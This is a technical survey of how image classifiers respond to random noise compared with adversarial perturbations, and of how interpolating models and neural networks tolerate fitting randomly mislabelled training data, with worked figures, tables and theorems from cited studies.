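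$$\sqrt{\frac dm}\;\Delta.$$

Their theorem bounds this length above and below with high probability. At the confidence setting they plot, the squared length is between 0.8 and 1.3 times the square of the formula's value for $m\ge250$. The bounds are much wider for $m=1$, because a single random line may run almost parallel to the boundary.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$ values, so $\sqrt d$ is about 388. Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 1 and the smallest attack has length 0.1. Its root-mean-square change per value is about 0.00026. A perturbation in a random direction must be about 388 times as long to cause an error. Its length is then about 39, which changes each value by about 0.1 and produces visible grain.

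If the attacker can instead search a random subspace with $m=0.01d$, or about 1,505 dimensions, the factor falls from 388 to 10. The perturbation then has length 1 and changes each value by about 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step in an 8-bit image and too small to see. Searching even ten random dimensions reduces the factor to about 123.

Fawzi and colleagues illustrated this with a subspace made from images of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The subspace had about one dimension for every 228 in the image. A combination of these words, too faint to see, made a network label the image a pineapple. The theorem does not strictly cover this example because the subspace was not random.

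### Boundary curvature

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, but a boundary that bends slowly enough gives nearly the same result as a flat one. To measure the bending, Fawzi and colleagues find the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches it at a given point without crossing it. They repeat this at every boundary point, and the curvature $\kappa$ is 1 divided by the smallest radius. A flat boundary has $\kappa=0$, and a sphere of radius $R$ has $\kappa=1/R$.

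How small $\kappa$ must be depends on how far sideways the perturbation travels. At a sideways distance $t$, a boundary of curvature $\kappa$ departs from its tangent plane by about $\kappa t^2/2$. A semi-random perturbation travels about $t=\sqrt{d/m}\,\Delta$, so the departure is about $\kappa\Delta^2d/(2m)$. This is small compared with $\Delta$ only if $\kappa\Delta$ is small compared with $m/d$. The theorem accordingly requires

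$$\kappa\,\Delta\le\frac{0.2}{\zeta}\cdot\frac md,$$

where $\zeta$ is a constant close to 1 for large $m$. Under this condition the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law holds up to constant factors. The condition applies separately to each pair of classes, so the sharp corners where three classes meet do not violate it.

The requirement is much stricter for random noise than for semi-random attacks. For a semi-random attack with $m=0.01d$, the balls must have a radius at least about 500 times the distance to the boundary. For random noise, where $m=1$, the radius must exceed 750,000 times that distance when $d=150{,}528$.

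The researchers tested the law on four trained networks: LeNet on MNIST, LeNet on CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 samples per network, they drew a random $m$-dimensional subspace and searched it for the smallest successful perturbation. They then divided the perturbation's length by the law's prediction, which is $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the length of the smallest unrestricted attack, so a perfect fit would give 1. The averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for $m$ from $d$ down to $d/100$. Individual results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST at $m=d/100$, where the subspace has only about eight dimensions.

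The smallest $m$ in these tests is well above $m=1$, the case of pure random noise. The researchers also did not measure $\kappa$ for the networks, because it is hard to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries and found that the boundaries were nearly flat there except where several classes meet. In one setting, the curvature in the slices was low enough to satisfy the condition at $m=0.001d$, but a slice can miss bending in other directions. The evidence for the $\sqrt{d/m}$ law is therefore strong for semi-random attacks and less direct for random noise.

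### From the error rate in noise to the nearest error

Ford and colleagues use the same geometry in reverse, starting from the error rate under noise to predict the distance to the nearest error. Suppose that the error set around a clean image $x$ is a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate also has standard deviation $\sigma$ in the direction of the boundary, whatever the dimension. If a fraction $p$ of the noisy images are errors, then $p=\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, and so

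$$\Delta=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For an error rate of $p=1\%$, the nearest error is $2.33\sigma$ from the original input. At $\sigma=0.1$ this distance is 0.23, while the noise typically has length 0.17 in three dimensions and 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. For CIFAR-10, an error rate that seems low for such large noise therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the original image than the typical noisy image is.

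The distance also grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing $p$ from 1% to one in a million moves the boundary only from $2.33\sigma$ to $4.75\sigma$. With $\sigma=0.1$, a half-space boundary at a distance of 0.5, the usual CIFAR attack radius, would cause errors on fewer than one in three million noisy images.

To test the formula on real networks, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level that caused a 1% error rate on each test image and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD found. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the half-space prediction. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter.

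At $\sigma=0.05$, the network misclassified about 1.7% of the noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image. From that rate, the formula predicts an error at distance 0.11 from the clean image, and PGD found one at 0.12. The researchers also averaged many of the misclassified copies. Each copy was about 2.8 away from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away and the network still misclassified it. Averaging cancels most of the noise, which differs from copy to copy, and leaves the component towards the error region that the copies share.

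The prediction was less accurate for a photograph of a panda. With noise at $\sigma=0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which predicts an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle class found one at 0.189, but an attack that could aim at any class reached a different wrong label, indri, at only 0.024. Errors under noise can therefore give a good estimate of the distance to one kind of error and still miss a much closer error of another kind.

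### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The half-space formula depends on the shape of the error set. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a related result for every shape. Consider all sets that Gaussian noise hits with a given probability $p$, and expand each set by including every point within distance $t$ of it. The theorem states that half-spaces gain the least probability from this expansion. For any error set $E$,

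$$\Pr\big[\text{the noisy image is within }t\text{ of }E\big]\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac t\sigma\right).$$

At $\sigma=0.1$ and $p=1\%$, at least half of all noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. No design or training method can avoid this without lowering the error rate in noise.

However, the inequality applies to noisy images, not to the clean image at the centre. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right at every point within 5.70 of the clean image and wrong everywhere else. At $\sigma=0.1$, the length of the noise has a mean of about 5.54 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so about 1% of noisy images are errors. A typical noisy image is 0.16 from an error, consistent with the theorem, but the clean image is 5.70 from one. Concluding that the clean image is vulnerable also requires evidence that the error set near it resembles a half-space,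 which the PGD measurements provide.

Ford and colleagues ran PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image to measure the distance to an error in five models. The median distance was close to the isoperimetric limit, the largest value that the error rate in noise permits. For a model near this limit, the distance can increase only if the error rate in noise falls.

The same expression turns into a guarantee if one changes the classifier. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, presents the standard result for randomized smoothing. If the top answer in the vote over noisy copies has probability at least $p_A$ and every other answer at most $p_B$, no perturbation of $\ell_2$ length below

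$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the vote. With $p_A=99\%$ and $p_B=1\%$ this radius is again $2.33\sigma$. The guarantee protects only the vote, so the original classifier may still make an error much closer to $x$.

### Models with different training

If noise and attacks find the same errors, training that reduces one kind of error should usually reduce the other. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error. Adversarial training increased the distance more than training on noise did, but increased the tolerated noise level less. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the half-space line, with errors further away than would be expected from its noise tolerance.

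The link did not hold for their adversarially trained MNIST network, which was more robust than the ordinary network to small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations but less accurate under noise. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.3$, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With noise that corrupted isolated pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%.

The researchers attribute this to thresholding, which turns each pixel black or white before the rest of the network uses it. With a threshold of 0.5, changes smaller than 0.5 don't affect fully black or fully white pixels. Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.3$ is unbounded and pushes about 5% of the black pixels over the threshold. The network's response to a perturbation is therefore far from linear, so the half-space formula no longer applies.

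### A separate property or a weak measurement

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat tolerance of random noise as worth measuring for its own sake. Their measure needs only the network's outputs, and it suggests an upper bound, with high probability, on the network's mean squared error when its inputs change by a given amount. For a network that reads a noisy sensor and faces no attacker, the average error matters most, and a rare error close to a clean input may matter little.

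Ford and colleagues instead see errors in noise and adversarial examples as two signs of the same problem. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks support this, since the error rate in large noise predicted the distance to the nearest error fairly well. But the prediction requires noise large enough to cause errors. If the boundary is flat, noise that causes an error once in 2,000 draws must be about 17 times as long as the smallest attack for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 118 times as long for a 224 by 224 colour image. This explains why Sutton and colleagues found so little in their ImageNet test, where the noise was only ten times as long as the attack.

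A noise test that finds no errors is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose a network classifies 10,000 noisy copies of one image correctly at $\sigma=0.1$. Even if the error set is a half-space, this shows with 95% confidence only that the nearest error is more than about 0.34 away, so an attack of length 0.5 may still succeed.

The second reading therefore explains more of the evidence on ordinary image networks, but it provides only an estimate. Its conversion from error rate to distance assumes a nearly flat boundary, and the MNIST network shows that training can produce a model for which the conversion fails. Users who need both the average error in noise and the distance to the nearest error have to measure both.

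### Larger images

The factor $\sqrt d$ compares noise with attacks on one model. It does not determine whether attacks become easier as inputs grow, because $\Delta$ may also change with $d$. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this by shrinking the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They trained 192 networks, each on one size, using four architectures with and without defences. The three tasks were to identify vegetable seeds, dishes of food and the AI generator that had produced an image.

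For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel value at which PGD succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified images. Multiplying this by $d$ and taking the square root gives the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation. The table compares the most robust network at the smallest size with the most robust at the largest.

| Task | Fall in mean squared change | $\ell_2$ length at 64 by 64 | $\ell_2$ length at 400 by 400 |
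|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | over 20-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks on larger images thus needed smaller changes to each pixel but a greater total length. The length grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while $\sqrt d$ grew by a factor of 6.25. The networks trained on large images were more vulnerable than a network that averages each block of pixels and then applies a fixed small-image classifier. For that network, the necessary change per pixel would stay the same, so the length would grow by the full factor of 6.25.

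The study did not test random noise. If the boundaries were nearly flat at every image size, noise would have to be about 111 times as long as the smallest attack to cause an error at 64 by 64 pixels, and 693 times as long at 400 by 400. This prediction has not been tested on real networks as images grow.

The results also weaken one proposed explanation of adversarial examples. Several theorems apply the isoperimetric idea to the images instead of to noise around one image, and imply that most images lie close to an error. One such theorem assumes that each class spreads over a sizeable part of the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. With their estimates, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative and therefore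 uninformative.

Attacks still became easier per pixel, and the researchers leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of the networks. Zhao also doubts that geometry alone explains adversarial examples in practice, because real images may lie near a structured set of much lower dimension than the full image space.

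## Experiments on fitting randomly mislabelled data

Random noise can also enter through the training labels. The experiments below leave the test inputs unperturbed, so they measure standard test error, not adversarial risk.

### Networks trained on random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random draws from the ten classes. They trained several networks on these labels, including small versions of the image networks Inception and AlexNet, without changing the training settings. The networks reproduced between 99.3% and 100% of the random labels. Their test accuracy was 9.8% to 10.6%, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the small Inception network also reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was 85.75%.

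On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

These networks had more than enough weights to fit any labels. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, this is about 102,000 weights, and the networks they trained had 1.2 to 1.7 million.

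The researchers also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily to 90% as the share of random labels increased. The networks had therefore learned from the correct labels while fitting the wrong ones.

### Kernel machines and the Bayes error

Belkin and colleagues ran similar tests on kernel machines and compared the results with the Bayes error. Redrawing a share $q$ of the labels uniformly from $k$ classes raises the Bayes error from $e$ to $q(k-1)/k+(1-q)e$. MNIST has ten classes and almost no ambiguous digits, so $e$ is close to zero. With $q=0.8$, the Bayes error becomes $0.8\times0.9=72\%$, compared with 90% for random guessing. Test error can be compared with these figures only if the test labels carry the same noise.

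The researchers first used artificial data with 50 input dimensions and two well-separated classes. With 1% label noise, the interpolating Gaussian kernel machine had a test error of about 1%, close to that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error. With 10% noise, it was slightly worse than the Bayes classifier. The researchers then moved the classes closer together, so that even the Bayes classifier was wrong on 15.9% of inputs. The kernel machine's error stayed within five percentage points of the Bayes error, with and without added noise.

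For MNIST they report exact figures at 10% noise. The formula above can convert these to errors on clean labels, because it holds for any classifier if $e$ is that classifier's error on clean labels. The table gives the results for 15,000 training images, with the converted values in the last column.

| Method | Error without added noise | Error on noisy labels, $q=10\%$ | Implied error on clean labels |
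|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, interpolating | 2.07% | 12.16% | 3.5% |
| Laplacian kernel, interpolating | 2.39% | 11.41% | 2.7% |
| One nearest neighbour | 4.60% | 21.21% | 13.6% |
| Five nearest neighbours | 4.32% | 13.06% | 4.5% |

About 9% of the training labels were wrong, and the first three methods fitted all of them. The nearest-neighbour rule's error on clean labels rose by nine percentage points, about the same as the share of wrong labels. The Gaussian kernel's error rose by only 1.4 points and the Laplacian kernel's by 0.3. The increase in error from fitting wrong labels therefore depends heavily on what the model predicts between the training inputs.

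At 80% noise, Belkin and colleagues found that the kernel machines' test error was still close to the Bayes error. But at this noise level, the noisy test labels make large differences between classifiers look small. By the same formula, a classifier that is wrong on half of the clean labels would have a test error of 82%, only ten points above the Bayes error. The result at 10% noise is stronger evidence that the kernel machines predict accurately.

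### Large norms and small errors

Adding label noise changed the norm of the fitted function far more than it changed the function's accuracy. Noise of 1% increased the norm more than tenfold on the well-separated artificial data, and significantly on MNIST. On TIMIT, a collection of speech sounds that are hard to classify even without added noise, adding 10% label noise made little difference to the norm.

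The norm rises because fitting a wrong label close to correct ones takes large weights of opposite sign, such as the 10 and $-10$ in the earlier example of two inputs with similarity 0.9. These weights largely cancel at an input that is about equally similar to both. If the similarities are 0.50 and 0.51, the two terms add only $10\times0.50-10\times0.51=-0.1$ to the output. The large weights still raise the norm, but they affect the test error only through inputs whose predicted class they change.

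Belkin and colleagues prove that for Gaussian kernels the norm must keep growing with the amount of data. Suppose that the labels are noisy and that a function classifies every training input correctly, a fixed share of them by at least a fixed margin. With high probability its norm then exceeds

$$A\,e^{B n^{1/d}}$$

for some positive constants $A$ and $B$. For a fixed dimension $d$, this bound eventually grows faster than any power of $n$. In 50 dimensions, though, $n^{1/d}$ increases only from 1.15 to 1.20 as $n$ goes from 1,000 to 10,000, so the theorem does not predict how large the norms were in the experiments.

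The growth of the norm matters because many classical bounds on the gap between training and test error increase with the norm. With noisy labels, these bounds grow to infinity as $n$ increases, even when the measured test error stays low. To explain the MNIST result at 80% noise, a bound would have to lie between 72% and 90%.

### Time needed to fit random labels

The two kernels differed much more in training time than in test accuracy. The table gives the number of epochs (passes through the training data) each kernel machine needed to reach zero classification error. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

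| Kernel | Labels | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | Original | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian | Random | 7 | 21 | 4 |
| Gaussian | Original | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian | Random | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

Belkin and colleagues suggest that smoothness explains the difference. The Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at each training input, so a model can change its output there without changing it much elsewhere. To do the same with the smooth Gaussian kernel, a model needs large weights that cancel one another, which take gradient methods many steps to reach. Yet models with either kernel predicted about equally well after fitting noisy labels, so how quickly a model fits noise is a poor guide to its test error.

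### Heavy label noise without an exact fit

The experiments with the highest noise levels did not involve interpolation. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept all the correctly labelled images, added many randomly labelled ones, and tested the trained networks on clean labels.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels drawn at random | Best test accuracy |
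|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 99% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (correct class among the top five) |

These networks could not have fitted their training labels. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labelled copies of each image, so an MNIST image appeared about 101 times, once with its correct label and about 100 times with random labels. A classifier gives every copy the same label. The most common label covers only about 15% of an image's copies on average, so training accuracy could not be much higher than that.

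Rolnick and colleagues also trained a network on 2,500 clean MNIST labels and took the noisy examples from other images, so the noisy labels no longer conflicted with the clean ones. Test accuracy was essentially the same as with conflicting labels. A network could in principle have fitted all of the labels in this experiment, but the researchers do not report whether theirs did.

Their explanation relies on averaging rather than exact fitting. Each training step averages the gradients over a batch of examples. The gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels point in a consistent direction. Larger batches improved accuracy, as this account predicts. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased.

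This tolerance also requires enough correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Zhang and colleagues instead randomized part of a fixed dataset, so adding noise also reduced the number of correct labels.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

More training data might eventually eliminate the increase in test error caused by fitting noise. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training methods by the limit of their expected test error as the number of training examples $n$ goes to infinity.

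| Class | Regression, squared error | Classification with $K$ balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Lowest possible value | Bayes error |
| Tempered | Finite, but above the lowest possible value | Between the Bayes error and $1-1/K$ |
| Catastrophic | Infinite | $1-1/K$, the error of guessing |

For kernel regression, the class depends on the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, which describe how heavily the kernel weights each of a series of basic patterns. If $\lambda_i$ falls like $i^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>1$ and the label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the interpolating function's squared error on noisy test labels approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$. Even a perfect predictor would have an error of $\sigma^2$ on those labels, so fitting the noise adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$.

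The Laplacian kernel has $\alpha=(d+1)/d$ for data in $d$ dimensions, so its extra error is $\sigma^2/d$, which in ten dimensions is a tenth of the noise variance. Both this kernel and the neural tangent kernel of common networks with rectified linear units (ReLU) are therefore tempered. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic because its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of $i$. Adding a fixed penalty on the norm makes kernel regression benign, but the fitted function no longer interpolates the data. These results are derived from an approximate formula for the test error, and simulations agreed with them.

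The Gaussian kernel's low error on MNIST is compatible with its catastrophic result, which describes the limit of infinite data. Belkin and colleagues measured the MNIST error with 15,000 images of 784 pixels. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, higher dimensions reduced the error at a given $n$, and the error began to grow at a larger $n$. MNIST is also a classification task, so a large numerical error does no harm if the predicted class is still correct.

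Mallinar and colleagues also trained neural networks on increasing amounts of noisy data, including on the task of telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. The networks that fitted their training labels were tempered, because their test error levelled off above the best possible value. In the classification tests, the error approached a straight line on which each additional percentage point of wrong labels added about one point of test error. The nearest-neighbour rule's error rose at the same rate on MNIST.

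On a task with two digits from SVHN, networks whose training was stopped early, at the best moment, approached zero test error as the amount of data grew, even with considerable label noise. When training continued until the same kind of network had fitted the noise, its test error levelled off at a higher value. The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks are benign or catastrophic on other tasks.

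### Recent experiments on memorized labels

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tracked this loss of accuracy epoch by epoch in a network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST for 200 epochs. They gave a chosen share of the images a random incorrect label, so a rate of 80% means 80% of the labels were wrong. The table shows averages over ten runs, with test accuracy measured on clean labels.

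| Wrong training labels | Training labels fitted | Best test accuracy during training | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 20% | 99.2% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 98.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 97.9% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 96.3% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

With noisy labels, test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. After five epochs at 40% noise, the network still gave the correct answer for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. By epoch 200 it gave the wrong training label for 98% of them.

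Baygorrea and Gomes define interpolation as fitting 99.9% of the training labels. No run with wrong labels reached this threshold under their main protocol, which used Adam, a common training algorithm, with a constant step size. When they switched to stochastic gradient descent, every run reached it, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. Averaged over the four noise rates, final accuracy was 39.8 points below its peak with stochastic gradient descent and 40.3 points below it with Adam. Most of the loss of accuracy therefore came before the fit was complete.

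A network's hidden layers can keep information that its output no longer reflects. In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) redrew 80% of the labels at random, leaving about 72% of all labels wrong. Trained on these labels, a fully connected network reached 34% test accuracy on MNIST, and a convolutional network reached 25% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

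They then classified the test images from the output of a single hidden layer. For each class, they collected the layer's outputs for all training images with that label, including the mislabelled ones, and found the main directions in which these outputs varied. They assigned each test image to the class whose directions made the smallest angle with the image's output. This raised test accuracy to more than 80% on MNIST and about 75% on Fashion-MNIST without using any corrected labels. These figures are somewhat inflated because they used test accuracy to pick the best layer.

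### Structured noise and human errors

Uniform noise is the easiest kind to tolerate because it spreads the wrong labels over all classes. With ten classes and random incorrect labels, the correct label remains the most common one in each class until 90% of the labels are wrong. If every mislabelled 3 becomes a 4, the Bayes classifier for the noisy data gives the wrong answer for 3s once more than half of them are mislabelled.

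Rolnick and colleagues tested noise that favoured certain wrong classes, with 20 noisy MNIST labels for each clean one. Accuracy was about the same as under uniform noise until the most common wrong label became almost as frequent as the correct one. Noise that favoured easily confused digits reduced accuracy slightly less than noise that favoured random classes.

A network can also learn the pattern in structured noise. Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels in each class to the next digit. After one epoch, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled images their wrong training label, compared with 0.8% under uniform noise at the same rate. It made the same mistake about equally often on correctly labelled images of the same digits, so it had not yet memorized individual errors.

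In the most extreme test, every training label was a random incorrect class. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10.1% obtained when labels were drawn uniformly from all ten classes. The network had learned to predict classes other than the correct one, so labels can carry information about the correct classes even when every label is wrong.

Human labelling errors usually depend on the image as well as its class. Annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred photo of a cat than a clear one, and similar blurred images may receive the same wrong label. More data would then reinforce the error instead of averaging it out. Results for uniform label noise may therefore overstate how well a model tolerates human mistakes.

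Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, compared how networks memorize artificial and human labelling errors. They computed the gradient of the loss in the last layer for each training example and measured how many directions these gradients covered. This number rose while the network was memorizing wrong labels and fell afterwards. They ranked the examples by how much each one added to the number at its peak. With 50% artificial noise on CIFAR-10, 95.0% of the top 100 examples had wrong labels. On CIFAR-10N, which contains real annotation errors, 94.4% did. The network thus seems to memorize both kinds of error in a similar way, although this measure does not show how much each kind lowers test accuracy.

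## Why a fitted wrong label costs little on average

On MNIST, the interpolating Laplacian kernel machine lost far less accuracy from fitting wrong labels than the nearest-neighbour rule did. Theorists have found two ways for a model to fit a wrong label while losing little accuracy on average. It can confine the label's effect to a small region around the training input, or spread it over a great many directions in which new inputs hardly vary.

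### Linear interpolation between training inputs

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) analyses simplicial interpolation, a method that lets us calculate the size of the region a wrong label affects. The method divides the space between the training inputs into simplices with a training input at every corner. A simplex is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three, and in $d$ dimensions it has $d+1$ corners. Inside each simplex, the prediction is the linear function that equals the given label at every corner.

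Every point $x$ in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners $v_i$, with weights $w_i$ that are at least zero and add up to 1. The prediction at $x$ is the same weighted average of the labels:

$$x=\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}w_iv_i,\qquad f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}w_iy_i.$$

Suppose the correct class is 0 throughout a simplex and one corner is mislabeled 1. The output at $x$ is then the weight of the mislabeled corner, and the classifier predicts 1 where this weight exceeds 1/2. These points form a smaller copy of the simplex that shares the mislabeled corner and has sides half as long. In $d$ dimensions, the copy has $1/2^d$ of the simplex's volume, so the classifier is wrong on that fraction of the simplex.

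The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong at every point closer to the mislabelled corner than to any other corner. These points make up about $1/d$ of the simplex, or by symmetry exactly $1/(d+1)$ if all edges have the same length.

| Dimension $d$ | Nearest neighbour | Linear interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | $8\times10^{-29}$% |

In high dimensions, a simplex often has several wrong corners. If 10% of labels are wrong and $d=10$, about 30% of simplices have at least two. Linear interpolation errs only where the wrong corners together have more than half of the weight. If label errors are independent and the test input is drawn uniformly from the simplex, linear interpolation errs about 1.0% of the time, compared with 10% for the nearest-neighbour rule. In 100 dimensions, it errs less than once in a billion times.

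Belkin, Hsu and Mitra prove a general version for two classes, assuming that the probability of a wrong label stays a fixed amount below 1/2. In the limit of infinite training data in a fixed dimension $d$, the classifier's error is at most $1+c_1e^{-c_2d}$ times the Bayes error, for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The simplices must be small for this bound to apply, and the number of training inputs needed to make them small grows exponentially with $d$.

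### The noise factor in regression

In regression, each label is the true value plus a random error $\xi_i$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the simplices are small enough for $f^*$ to be nearly constant within each one, the prediction error at $x$ is $\sum_i w_i\xi_i$. The errors are independent, so the products of different errors average zero, and the expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{d+1}\mathbb{E}[w_i^2].$$

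For a uniformly drawn test input, the weight $w_i$ exceeds $t$ with probability $(1-t)^d$, because the points where it does form a copy of the simplex scaled by $1-t$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[w_i^2]=\int_0^1 2t(1-t)^d\,dt=\frac{2}{(d+1)(d+2)},$$

and adding up the $d+1$ corners gives an expected squared error of

$$\frac{2}{d+2}\,\sigma^2.$$

The factor is 0.167 for $d=10$ and 0.020 for $d=100$. A nearest-neighbour prediction has a factor of 1 because it contains the full error of one label. A plain average of the $d+1$ labels would have a factor of $1/(d+1)$, which is 0.091 for $d=10$ and 0.010 for $d=100$. The factor for passing exactly through every label is therefore a little less than twice the factor for averaging the same labels.

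For any fixed dimension, the factor stays above zero however much data there is, so the overfitting is tempered rather than benign. Mallinar and colleagues' approximate formula for the Laplacian kernel gives a similar extra error, $\sigma^2/d$. In one dimension, the Laplacian kernel's minimum-norm interpolant approaches simplicial interpolation, which draws straight lines between neighbouring training points, as the kernel gets wider. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra conjecture that simplicial interpolation can also help explain kernel machines and neural networks in higher dimensions.

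### Weights that become infinite at the training inputs

A local average can pass through every label if a training input's weight grows without limit as the test input approaches it. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, use the predictor

$$f(x)=\frac{\sum_i K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)\,y_i}{\sum_i K\big((x-x_i)/h\big)},\qquad K(u)=\|u\|_2^{-a}\ \text{ for }\|u\|_2\le1,$$

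with $K(u)=0$ at larger distances. The bandwidth $h$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Very close to $x_i$, the weight of $y_i$ exceeds all the others combined and the prediction approaches $y_i$. Further away, $y_i$ is one label among many.

Suppose a test input in ten dimensions has 100 training inputs in its neighbourhood, with $h=1$ and $a=2$. One has the wrong label 1, and the other 99 have the correct label 0. The correct labels have an average weight of 1.25, or about 124 in total. At a distance of 0.5 from the test input, the wrong label has a weight of 4 and moves the prediction from 0 to only about 0.03. It outweighs the correct labels combined only within a distance of about 0.09, and a ball of that radius fills about $3\times10^{-11}$ of the neighbourhood.

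The remaining error has two sources. Averaging over a wider neighbourhood reduces the contribution of the noise, which is at most a constant times $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$, but it also mixes in true values from further away. If $f^*$ changes by at most $L\|x-z\|_2^\beta$ between inputs $x$ and $z$, for some $\beta\le1$, the squared error from this mixing is at most $L^2h^{2\beta}$. Choosing $h=n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$ balances the two and gives a standard risk of at most

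$$C\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

No method can guarantee a faster rate for all functions of this smoothness, whether or not it interpolates. The proof requires $0<a<d/2$. Otherwise, the squared weights would have an infinite average, and the labels of a few nearby points could contribute too much noise.

The cut-off at distance $h$ matters. Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025), in *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, study two-class classification with weights $\|x-x_i\|_2^{-a}$ that extend to all training inputs. The $i$-th closest training input lies at a distance roughly proportional to $i^{1/d}$, so its weight is proportional to $i^{-a/d}$. The behaviour depends on how the sum of these weights grows:

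- If $a>d$, the sum converges, so a few close neighbours decide the prediction. Overfitting is tempered.
- If $a=d$, the sum grows like $\ln n$, and the share of any single label slowly falls to zero. Devroye, Györfi and Krzyżak proved in 1998 that overfitting is then benign.
- If $a<d$, distant inputs have most of the weight. For some target functions, the error stays above a constant even when almost no labels are wrong.

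Convergence at $a=d$ is slow. With a million training inputs, the closest label still has about 7% of the total weight. Setting the weights to zero beyond some distance removes the influence of distant inputs, so the method can use a smaller exponent, which gives the optimal convergence rate.

*Deep learning* (2021) describes the resulting function as a smooth local average with small spikes at the training inputs. Belkin illustrates this with noisy data from a straight line. The prediction is far from the true line at most training inputs but close to it at most points between them.

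### Ordinary kernels in a fixed dimension

The standard kernels do not produce such narrow spikes. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) prove in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that the Laplacian kernel's minimum-norm interpolant is inconsistent in any fixed odd dimension, meaning that its standard risk does not approach the best possible value as the training set grows. With high probability, the gap between the two stays above a positive constant for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data.

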